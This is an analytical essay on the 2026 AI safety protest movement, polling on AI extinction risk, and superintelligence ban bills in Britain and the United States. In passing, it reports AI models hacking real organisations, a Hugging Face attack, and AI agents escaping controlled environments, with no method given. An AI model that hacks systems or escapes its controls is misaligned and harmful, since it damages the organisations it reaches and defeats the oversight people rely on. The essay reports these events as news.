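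The drop in turnout in September, after a summer of news about rogue AI, doesn't show that fewer people were worried. The first two marches took place on Saturdays, but the third began at nine on a Thursday morning, when most people are at work. It coincided with the last day of Dreamforce, a technology conference that had brought about 43,000 people to the city, with Altman and Amodei among the speakers. The organisers may have accepted a smaller crowd to reach a more important audience.

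The demands had also grown. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reports that the marchers wanted a global treaty and a pause until there were stronger safeguards and international rules. They also urged employees to leave OpenAI and Anthropic, and asked the city to declare an AI state of emergency.

Many more people learned of the marches from news coverage than saw them on the street. Newspapers in India reported on the first two, and Reuters circulated a video of the second. But in September the New York Post reported that the protest "drew only a small crowd", so the extra attention may not have helped.

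#### A claimed success

In its invitation to a march, Stop The AI Race cites remarks by two company heads at Davos in January 2026. Hassabis said he would be open to a conditional pause, which had been the main demand of the protest outside DeepMind four months earlier. Amodei said he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones involved.

These remarks are encouraging for the group, but they are weak evidence that its protest worked. Hassabis was answering a journalist's question and may have held the same view before anyone protested outside his office. The group's case would be stronger if he had rejected the idea in an earlier interview. Being open to a pause also falls short of the public commitment the marchers want. By July, the companies had not directly answered the marchers.

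#### The charge that the panic is manufactured

After the September march, Welborn (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, shared a post by Leslie Eastman of the website Legal Insurrection. Eastman thought the "carefully curated message and custom t-shirts" suggested that the movement was not grassroots, and compared the protesters' warnings to earlier episodes of "mass hysteria".

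The organisers had described their situation differently. The day before the march, and before Eastman's post, Max Blair told KTVU that some politicians and company heads were moving in the right direction, but that "we need a groundswell of public support". He did not claim that this support already existed.

T-shirts are poor evidence of wealthy backers, because a few volunteers can afford to print them. Records of who paid the organisers would be much better evidence. Anyone with the money to manufacture a panic would also probably have recruited more than a few dozen people. Even proof of wealthy backers would not show that the marchers were insincere or that the protest had no effect. The Tea Party, an American conservative movement, included national organisations such as FreedomWorks, and its first large rallies still appear to have changed votes.

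### Rain on the day of the rally

On 15 April 2009, the deadline for American tax returns, the Tea Party held rallies in 542 counties. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people took part. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) studied whether bigger rallies led to more Republican votes in the 2010 elections. They couldn't simply compare counties with large and small rallies, because conservative counties would probably have had larger rallies and more Republican voters anyway.

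The researchers compared counties where it rained on the day of the rallies with counties where it stayed dry. Rain keeps some people at home, and among counties equally likely to get rain in April, chance determines which ones get it on a particular day. Rain therefore made rallies smaller in some counties more or less at random. The wet and dry counties had voted in similar ways before 2009.

At least a tenth of an inch of rain roughly halved attendance, reducing it by 0.082 per cent of a county's population. In the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives, Republicans received fewer votes in the wet counties, by 1.04 per cent of the population. If the rain affected votes only by keeping protesters at home, dividing one figure by the other gives the effect of each additional protester:

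**1.04 ÷ 0.082 ≈ 12.7 Republican votes**

The full model gives 12.6 extra votes per protester, with a margin of error from about 4 to 21. One protester can't talk a dozen strangers into voting, so something else must have multiplied the effect. Madestam and colleagues think it was the local groups that formed around the rallies. Dry counties had about 13 per cent more Tea Party organisers a year later, and roughly twice as many people at the 2010 rallies. In October 2010, strong support for the movement was about 6 percentage points higher in dry districts than in wet ones. Representatives from dry districts also cast about one more conservative vote that year, out of 24 that a conservative organisation scored. These effects had not faded after a year, unlike the rise in carbon offsets.

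The figure of 12.6 votes per protester relies on a weak assumption, that rain mattered only by reducing turnout at the rallies. Rain may also have lowered the spirits of those who came, and local newspapers published 20 to 25 per cent fewer articles about the movement in the week of a wet rally, so the figure may be too high. The comparison between wet and dry counties does not depend on this assumption. Madestam and colleagues also repeated the comparison using rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008, when there were no rallies, and found no overall effect as large.

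#### Why three marches are too few

The same design can't be used on three marches in one city. San Francisco is also home to the companies, so no other city makes a good comparison. MIRI's planned march on Washington would be much larger, but it too would happen in one place on one day.

Even a national day of small protests would probably not be enough to detect a change in votes. Suppose PauseAI held rallies of 50 people in 30 cities, and rain halved the turnout in ten of them. Each wet city would lose 25 protesters. If each protester added a dozen votes, as in the Tea Party study, the difference would be 300 votes per wet city, too few to detect among several hundred thousand. AI protesters also had no party of their own to vote for, whereas the Tea Party mostly supported the Republicans.

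New volunteers would be easier to detect, since a local group with 20 members would notice five more. PauseAI would need to count attendance the same way everywhere and list every planned rally, including any cancelled because of rain. It would also have to record where and when people joined over the following year. If more cities were willing than the organisers could help, they could choose between them by lot instead of relying on the weather. For the marches that have already happened, Trazzi could at least find out how many of the July marchers were still active in the autumn.

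### Disruptive groups and their moderate allies

A small group can attract attention by blocking a road or damaging something, but this may turn people against its cause. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments in which extreme protests made people identify less with causes such as animal rights and opposition to abortion. However, a disruptive group might make its quieter allies look reasonable.

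*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this second possibility in two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group that wanted either better conditions on farms (the moderate aim) or an end to all use of animal products (the radical aim). The group used either peaceful marches and teach-ins or radical tactics, which included blocking traffic, pouring blood and entrails over streets and, in some cases, advocating violence. All participants then read the same description of another, moderate group. The other experiment used a similar design with climate groups.

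| Average support | First group peaceful | First group disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| For the first group (animal rights) | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| For the moderate second group (animal rights) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| For the moderate second group (climate) | 69.3 | 73.2 |

In both the animal rights and climate experiments, disruptive tactics by one group increased support for its moderate ally, because the ally's methods looked milder by contrast. The increase was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers varied). In the animal rights experiment, the disruptive group lost about four times as much support as its ally gained. The two experiments used different scales, so their scores aren't comparable.

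In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found less consistent results in two smaller experiments. In a British dispute over a university's catering, a radical group raised support for the moderates. In an American dispute over fracking, the radical group lowered support for itself instead.

In Simpson and colleagues' first experiment, a radical aim, as opposed to radical tactics, had no clear effect on support for the moderate group. This weakens the hope that MIRI's demand for a ban makes transparency rules look like a sensible compromise, because MIRI pursues its radical aim by conventional means: books, briefings and adverts. However, the experiment measured support for groups, so it leaves open whether an extreme demand can make a milder law more popular.

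The results also have little bearing on the San Francisco marches, since Simpson and colleagues used marches as their example of moderate tactics. A hunger strike is extreme, but it harms the striker rather than other people, so it doesn't fit either category well.

If an AI group turned to blockades or vandalism, ControlAI and the Center for AI Safety might not benefit. Participants in the experiments read about the radical and moderate groups within minutes of each other, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge may favour a contrast between them. Most people also already know of respectable animal charities, but someone who first learns of the AI safety movement from a news report about smashed windows has nothing milder to compare it with. When she hears of ControlAI a month later, she may assume it is the same sort of organisation.

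Opponents would encourage her to think so, and the overlap between the groups would help them. For example, MIRI's newsletter publicised the March protest, and Trazzi has both led marches and made educational videos. The randomised test suggested for adverts could measure this risk. It would use a news report of a disruptive AI protest instead of the advert and, a few weeks later, ask participants about a moderate AI safety organisation they had never heard of.

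## What national polls can and cannot show

If films, adverts and marches change enough minds, the change should eventually appear in national polls. Pollsters have often asked Americans about AI since 2023, but they have rarely repeated a question word for word, so few of their results can be compared. They have also asked about different things: whether people worry about AI in general, whether they believe it could kill everyone, and how important they consider the issue.

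### General worry has grown

Pew Research Center (2025) asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 50 per cent in 2025. But it had already reached 52 per cent in August 2023, so it hardly changed in the two years when ControlAI began briefing lawmakers and creators began making paid videos.

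Other questions show a later rise. According to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 63 per cent of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, 7 points more than two years earlier. In Quinnipiac University's polling (2026), the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives rose by 11 points in less than a year. In Australia, Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports that the share holding this view rose by 8 points.

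| Repeated question | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew, US) | 37% (2021), 52% (2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Extremely or very worried (Fox News, US voters) | 56% (2023) | 63% (December 2025) |
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac, US) | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| More problems than it solves (Roy Morgan, Australia) | 57% (2023) | 65% (October 2025) |
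| Risk of human extinction within 20 years (Roy Morgan, Australia) | 20% (2023) | 25% (October 2025) |

Pew's result doesn't necessarily contradict the others. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 could be far more worried now and still give Pew the same answer.

The first four questions measure opinion about superintelligence poorly, because a respondent may be thinking of her job, her children's homework or her electricity bill. All the readings in the table also predate the Hugging Face attack of July 2026.

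The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a newer survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published on 8 October. In it, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent that the pace was about right, and 8 per cent that it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Without earlier results for the same questions, though, these figures show only how people felt that autumn.

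### Belief in catastrophe

Roy Morgan's question about extinction comes closest to tracking opinion on the campaigners' central claim over time. The rise from 20 to 25 per cent is modest, and it occurred in Australia, where the main campaigns have done little.

In the United States, the nearest equivalent is a pair of polls by Reuters and Ipsos. In May 2023, 61 per cent of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). In August 2025, 58 per cent feared that "AI could risk the future of humankind" and 20 per cent disagreed, according to Government Technology. The three-point difference can't be read as a fall, because the wording had changed. The samples may also differ. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) explains that the second poll used a panel recruited by random sampling,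 which may not match the people who answered online in 2023.

The earlier poll is still informative because it predates most of the campaigning. Ipsos finished it two weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, and more than two years before MIRI's book. Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds* quotes Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, who already thought public opinion was "consistent with the need to take action". Most of the campaigning therefore can't have produced the majority the poll found, though the pause letter and the attention to ChatGPT may have helped.

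#### The POLITICO poll

The news organisation POLITICO commissioned the firm Public First to question 2,064 American adults online between 13 and 15 September 2026. Respondents rated the risk that AI would destroy humanity, then chose between pausing AI development and continuing it. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives the answers by how people voted in 2024:

| Answer | All adults | Trump voters | Harris voters |
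|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| Pause development | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| Continue development | 31% | 40% | 28% |
| Don't know whether to pause or continue | 22% | 16% | 13% |

The first three rows add up to the 63 per cent that made headlines. Without the people who chose "moderate", the total is 37 per cent. A moderate risk of human extinction sounds dreadful if taken literally, but some respondents may have picked the middle option because they had no firm view. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) goes further than the answers allow, since POLITICO asked how large the risk is, not how frightened people are.

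Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on POLITICO's polling in six countries, paraphrases the pause question as a choice between pausing development to reduce the risks, because AI is good enough now, and continuing it for the sake of significant benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain. But someone who is happy with today's chatbots and sees no need for better ones could choose the pause without any fear of extinction.

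### How wording moves the answer

In 2023, YouGov found that 69 per cent of Americans supported a pause, 21 points more than POLITICO found in 2026. Worry about AI was growing, so the gap probably reflects the wording of the questions rather than a collapse in support. YouGov asked about a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development" and told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one because they feared "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov did not mention any benefits that a pause might delay, whereas POLITICO gave them as the reason against a pause.

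Small differences in wording matter even within one survey. In the summer of 2025 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,509 Americans how concerned they were about a list of issues. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85 per cent were concerned about "loss of human oversight in AI use", while its *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 69 per cent of the same people were concerned about "AI dominating humans". Both phrases could describe losing control of AI, but the first also covers a company that lets software reject job applications without anyone checking.

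Both totals include people who were only "somewhat" concerned. Without them, concern about oversight drops from 85 to 58 per cent and concern about domination from 69 to 41. A campaigner and an AI company could therefore describe the same answers very differently without misquoting a number.

Sponsors choose the questions and decide what to publish. In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, commissioned a YouGov poll in which 63 per cent of voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence (Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*). The Future of Life Institute released its own poll with its statement of October 2025, in which 64 per cent of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever. The total helps a campaign for a prohibition, but because it combines people who want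 a conditional halt with people who want a permanent ban, it does not show how many respondents would accept the Future of Life Institute's conditions.

The similar results don't prove that the sponsors rigged the polls. Reuters and Ipsos, which weren't promoting a bill, found in August 2025 that 67 per cent of Americans expected AI to have consequences people could not control. But they didn't ask what to do about superintelligence, so their poll can't confirm the sponsors' findings about a ban. Sponsored polls also differ in what they find. *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), from the AI policy group Fathom, reports that Americans are narrowly more excited than concerned about AI, while Pew finds them much more concerned than excited.

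A better question would include a reason to refuse. Fox News came closer than most in December 2025, when it asked voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, but "careful" is an easy word to agree with. A question about superintelligence could mention a drawback, such as slower medical research or the loss of an economic lead, to measure how much support remains.

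#### The reported collapse in concern

Critics of messages about extinction sometimes claim that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, and they attribute these figures to the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey. Such a fall, if real, would count heavily against the campaigners' approach, because it would have happened while they were talking about extinction.

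The fall is probably not real. Trippenbach and colleagues describe only one round of fieldwork for that survey, in June 2025. One round can't measure a change over two years, so the 67 per cent presumably came from an earlier survey. The two figures show a trend only if both surveys used the same question, the same five countries and the same sampling method, and there is no good reason to assume that they did.

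Trippenbach and colleagues also cited Seismic's survey as part of their evidence that this concern was "holding steady" at around 60 per cent. A halving would have supported their case against leading with extinction, so they had no reason to omit one. In a July 2025 press release, the Seismic Foundation described concern about AI as close to becoming mainstream.

A different way of counting could produce most of the supposed 31-point fall. In Verasight's survey, leaving out people who were only somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans lowered the share counted as concerned by 28 points. This may not explain the difference between Seismic's numbers, but until someone shows that both came from the same question asked in the same way, they are not sound evidence against the campaigns.

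### Where AI ranks among other problems

Belief that AI will cause human extinction has little to do with voters' political priorities. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that highly, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both.

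The gap already existed in 2023, when 22 per cent of Americans surveyed by the research group Rethink Priorities thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, but 72 per cent worried about AI little or not at all. Noah Wilson, who cites the survey on LessWrong, thinks people haven't grasped what the danger implies, and that explaining it would make them care.

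There are other explanations. Some respondents may not mean what they say, because calling extinction "likely" in a survey has no consequences for them. Others may believe it but see no way to help. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that he didn't know where AI would end up and that "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He brought up *The Terminator*, but his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. More information might prompt the people Wilson has in mind to act, but someone who feels powerless needs a reason to think that a letter to Congress would make a difference.

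Measures of priority also depend on how many issues people can choose. *What the public really thinks about AI* cites two polls from December 2025. In one, people named five problems for the government to work on, and 3 per cent mentioned anything about technology, AI or social media. In the other, 7 per cent of voters chose AI as a top-five issue. The Argument's figure of 6 per cent came from a different question, so comparing it with these results cannot show a trend. All three polls took place before the summer's hacking incidents. Repeating The Argument's question now would be more useful for judging the campaigns than running another poll on whether AI is dangerous.

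### The summer of 2026

If a pollster repeated that question and found that 12 per cent of voters now put AI in their top two issues, campaigners who wanted to claim the credit would first have to rule out a good deal of news as the cause.

Hostility to AI was widespread before the summer. In May, Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reported that local resistance had helped cancel a record number of data centres in the first quarter. The Hugging Face attack, the news that Anthropic's models had hacked real organisations too, and the AI company employees' letter all followed in July.

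Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", had over 110 million views by 9 September, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. On 12 September Dario Amodei called for companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea.

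POLITICO's poll began the next day. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that on the poll's last day, 15 September, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon headlined a forum in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly. So respondents answered during one of the most intense weeks ever of news about extinction, and campaigners were adding to that news. Even if POLITICO had asked the same question in June, we could not have worked out from the difference how much the campaigners contributed.

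ControlAI's adverts now get about 200 million impressions a year in the United States. A single post by Coxon got more than half that many views within days, though some came from outside the country. Even Miotti, who has an interest in promoting ControlAI's work, wrote that Coxon's warning "caused lawmakers the world over to wake up".

The rises that Fox News and Quinnipiac measured came before all this, so the summer's events can't have caused them. The campaigns aren't the obvious cause either. Job cuts, data centres and lawsuits over chatbots were in the news during the same period, and they are much more relevant to a question about daily life than rogue superintelligence is.

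Campaigns may still have influenced how people interpreted the events. Someone who had watched a video about AI escaping human control might see the Hugging Face attack as an early example rather than an ordinary case of hacking. POLITICO also found that only 26 per cent of Americans considered AI leaders' warnings a marketing stunt. Years of warnings from people with no AI product to sell might have made that suspicion less common, but a national poll can't show whether they did.

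If a campaign had run a randomised test of its video in the spring, it could ask both groups in the autumn what they thought had happened at Hugging Face. Both groups would have been exposed to the same news, so any clear difference in their answers would probably be due to the video.

### A campaign too small to see

Even in a quiet year, most campaigns would be too small to show up in a national poll. A simple calculation gives the size of the effect:

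**Change in the national figure = share of adults reached × share of those persuaded**

A campaign that reaches 5 per cent of adults and changes the mind of one in ten of them moves the national figure by half a percentage point. In a poll of 1,000 people, about 50 would have come across the campaign and about five would have changed their minds.

The margin of error of such a poll is about 3.1 points. Measuring a change means comparing two polls, each with its own error, so the margin on the difference is about 4.4 points (3.1 × √2). The campaign's half-point change would fall well within that margin. By the formula used earlier for testing adverts, detecting it reliably would require about 157,000 people in each poll.

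Yet half a percentage point is about 1.35 million American adults, more than seven times the number of people on ControlAI's email list. A campaign could do very well without visibly changing the polls, so steady results don't prove that it failed.

To move the national figure by 4.4 points at the same rate of persuasion, a campaign would have to reach 44 per cent of adults. If it reached only 5 per cent, it would have to persuade nearly nine in ten of them. Wilson's small experiment is weak evidence that such a rate is possible. In it, 79 per cent of 100 participants said a short text had made them more concerned, but becoming more concerned takes much less than changing one's mind, and the experiment had the same weaknesses as the Harvard survey of MIRI's talk. A single campaign is therefore an unlikely explanation for a sudden jump in a poll. Larger polls would make small changes visible,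 but they would not show who caused them.

### The parties have changed places

In 2023 Republicans were, if anything, more worried about AI than Democrats were. Gizmodo reports that 70 per cent of Donald Trump's 2020 voters thought AI threatened humanity, compared with 60 per cent of Joe Biden's. Three months later the parties were almost level in a YouGov poll on the same theme, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). By 2026 Democrats were more worried.

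| Poll | Belief or concern | Republicans or Trump voters | Democrats or Biden/Harris voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | AI threatens humanity | 70% | 60% |
| YouGov, August 2023 | AI could someday threaten human existence | 78% | 75% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 37% | 46% |
| POLITICO, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 60% | 70% |
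| AP-NORC, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about half | about three-quarters |

The POLITICO row uses Landymore's totals. Blaze Media's figures add up to 61 and 72 per cent, which makes little difference. YouGov's March 2026 question covers any technology, so its lower numbers don't mean that fear of AI had fallen.

Each question in the table appears only once, but the results point in the same direction, and some questions that pollsters have repeated support it. According to Fox News, worry about AI rose by 10 points among Democrats and 7 points among all voters in the two years to December 2025. Common Dreams cites an Associated Press poll in which the share of Democrats highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from about half in 2025 to about two-thirds in 2026. About four in ten Republicans were highly concerned.

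The parties differ more clearly in their general feelings about AI than in their views on extinction. In an NBC News poll of March 2026, reported in Newsmax's *Poll* (2026), Republicans were 33 per cent positive and 33 per cent negative about AI, while Democrats were 20 per cent positive and 56 per cent negative. A month later, Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* found that 53 per cent of Republicans had a favourable view of AI, while 61 per cent of Democrats had an unfavourable one. But in POLITICO's poll, 17 per cent of Trump voters and the same share of Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

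AI does not yet appear to be a partisan issue like abortion. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and described AI as "not a polarized issue". Most Democrats and most Republicans want the government to keep AI under human control. Voters also don't associate the issue with either party. When NBC asked which party handled AI better, 20 per cent chose the Republicans and 19 per cent the Democrats. A Republican pollster who worked on the survey called the issue "up for grabs".

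Voters are more divided over what to do about the risk than over the risk itself. In POLITICO's poll, the gap between Harris and Trump voters was 10 points on the risk and 14 on a pause. Trump has opposed slowing down because he thinks China would gain an advantage, and Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were more likely than Democrats to consider competition with China important. Sanders has proposed a bill to ban superintelligence. Voters who have never thought about the subject can now guess which answer their side favors.

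The partisan gap in worry about AI is a danger for campaigns that need votes from both parties, and it may explain why they are so keen to have Bannon and Sanders appear together. But the gap may have more to do with who is in power than with AI. Republicans were more worried than Democrats in May 2023, when Biden was president, and Democrats are more worried under Trump. If people trust a risky technology less when the other party is in power, the gap should narrow or reverse again under a Democratic president.

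## From public concern to legislation in Britain and the United States

In September 2026, lawmakers in London and Washington introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the House of Commons, presented his on the 8th, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar introduced theirs on the 23rd. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) linked both bills to growing fear of systems that escape human control. Neither government supports a ban, so neither bill is likely to become law soon. But the British bill's history is especially well documented, which makes it a good case for studying what a campaign contributed.

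### How a ban reached the House of Commons

Before winning the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It had introduced no such bill by October 2025, when a peer asked which powers ministers were considering over superintelligent AI. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that the possibility of such systems "must be taken seriously" but that existing rules covered AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A month later Sobel (2025), in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, urged his party to keep its promise by outlawing the pursuit of superintelligence.

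The House of Lords held two short debates the next month. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened the first on 8 January and thanked ControlAI for its support "in preparing this speech" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He asked the government to acknowledge that superintelligence threatens extinction, to prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and to champion an international prohibition. Lord Goldsmith quoted both open letters of 2023. Baroness Kidron spoke instead about Britain's dependence on American technology companies, and Baroness Bennett about power cuts and polluted data.

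On 29 January, Lord Hunt asked what plans the government had for an international moratorium. According to the Parallel Parliament transcript, he and Baroness Foster also thanked ControlAI. About half of the ten peers who spoke before the minister wanted a moratorium or prohibition, and the rest doubted that one would work. Lord Tarassenko, for example, thought it would be unenforceable and preferred a consultation on regulating general AI, including whether to compel companies to open their models to safety tests. Baroness Lloyd, the minister, said she was "unable to speculate on any further legislation". On 3 February another minister told the Lords that the government would legislate "where necessary", but without stifling innovation (Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026)). He was answering Baroness Berger, who by July was leading the push in Parliament through ControlAI,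 as Fortune (2026) reported.

By March, Sobel had made a first, smaller attempt at legislation. He worked with ControlAI on an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and more than ten MPs from several parties supported the amendment. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* explains that it would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency, as a last resort. It would also define superintelligence in law, possibly for the first time anywhere, but would not ban it. *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that lawmakers and researchers at an event in Parliament on 7 September were still calling for AI safeguards in the same bill.

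#### The text of Sobel's bill

The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence in Britain. It would also let the authorities monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to building one, and would commit the government to seeking an international ban.

The bill, as quoted by Mondaq, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. This definition avoids any comparison with human intelligence, which critics such as Jerry Kaplan consider meaningless. But an inspector would have to judge whether an unfinished system will be able to defeat the authorities, because once a system has shown that it can, the ban has failed. In practice, the ban would therefore depend mostly on the rules on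 precursors, which would have to be strict enough to stop a superintelligence without also stopping much of the ordinary AI development that Sobel's supporters want to protect.

#### Procedure and prospects

UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists Sobel's proposal as a Ten Minute Rule motion on the Commons agenda for 8 September. Under this rule, a backbencher gets ten minutes to argue for a new law, an opponent may reply for as long, and the House decides whether the bill can be introduced. Agreement at this stage has almost no consequences for the government, so it is weak evidence that MPs support the bill's content.

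The Commons set the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principle, for Friday 13 November. MPs use Fridays to debate bills that the government did not propose, usually starting with those whose sponsors won places in a ballot. If time runs out before MPs reach a bill, a single member can block it by calling out "object". Backbenchers introduce dozens of Ten Minute Rule bills in a session, and at most a handful become law, usually because the government chooses to let them through.

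Private members' bills very rarely become law, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* by the law firm Pinsent Masons. An earlier bill of this kind, which would have regulated AI much more mildly, began in the House of Lords in March 2025. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no stage after the bill's first reading, which is a formality.

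The government rejected Sobel's bill but said it was "exploring" narrower action on risks to national security (Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Three days later, more than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to reconsider. According to Stan, they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. Former ministers know how governments make decisions and may still have friends in office. The group also wanted Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to gather "a coalition of the willing".

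### The American bill and the White House Accord

Sanders had been moving towards a ban for months. In March he and Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop data centre construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Bernie Sanders's Senate office, 2026) begins with warnings of catastrophe from experts and industry leaders. The press release quoted the 2023 pause letter, including its call for governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" (Bernie Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

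On 3 September, he and Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to demand this outright. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes well beyond Sobel's bill:

- Companies would have to pause all advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.
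- They would then need federal approval before they deployed an advanced system.
- People who broke the prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution.
- The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.
- The United States would pursue international agreements and use measures such as export controls to prevent anyone else from building one.

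*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some products already on sale meet that definition. The press release, reposted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses a narrower definition, AI that exceeds people in most domains. If courts applied the broader definition, Congress would have banned much of today's industry, which is more than ControlAI says it wants.

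Several AI company employees endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". But the press release names no sponsors besides Sanders and Casar, both from the progressive left. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The majority party chairs the committees, and a chair who dislikes a bill can refuse to give it a hearing. Even if the bill got through committee, it would normally need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and then Donald Trump's signature.

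Trump chose voluntary measures instead. In June he had signed an order that invites companies to share new models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. He also vowed never to "stifle" AI.

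The accord gives something to people who wanted outsiders to check the companies' work, but nothing to those who want a ban or a conditional halt. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" had asked for government support for an international effort, not a promise of good conduct from their employers. Earlier in September, ten House members from both parties had urged a middle course, asking their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills already before Congress because AI agents had escaped controlled environments. Those bills are more likely than Sanders's to attract Republican votes.

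### Why worry may not become law

Paul Burstein's *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003) reviews 30 studies of how often governments do what the public wants. Opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases in which researchers had measured its effect, and the effect was stronger on issues people cared about more. The effect remained when researchers accounted for the activities of interest groups and parties.

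This is encouraging for campaigners, but Burstein warned that the findings might not apply widely. Researchers tend to study issues that are already prominent, and governments probably respond less often on less prominent ones. AI was still one of these in June 2026, when few American voters ranked it among their top issues. Little spontaneous demand had appeared in Britain either. An official petition for action on superintelligence needed 10,000 signatures by 20 September to get a government reply, and UK Parliament's website at one point showed 63. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, an American petition on Resistbot for Sanders's bill, had 645 signers when the goal on its page was 1,000. Its creator wrote on 10 September that she was horrified by that day's news of warnings from Anthropic researchers. She is a rare documented case of someone responding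 to a news story with a specific demand on a legislator, though one case doesn't show how other people respond. Small petitions often fail because nobody promotes them, so these two are only weak evidence of indifference.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a bleaker conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They checked whether policy changes proposed in 1,779 poll questions between 1981 and 2002 happened within four years. Changes that 80 per cent of the public favoured happened only about 43 per cent of the time. When Gilens and Page accounted for the views of affluent citizens and organised interest groups, they found that average citizens' views had almost no influence on whether a change happened.

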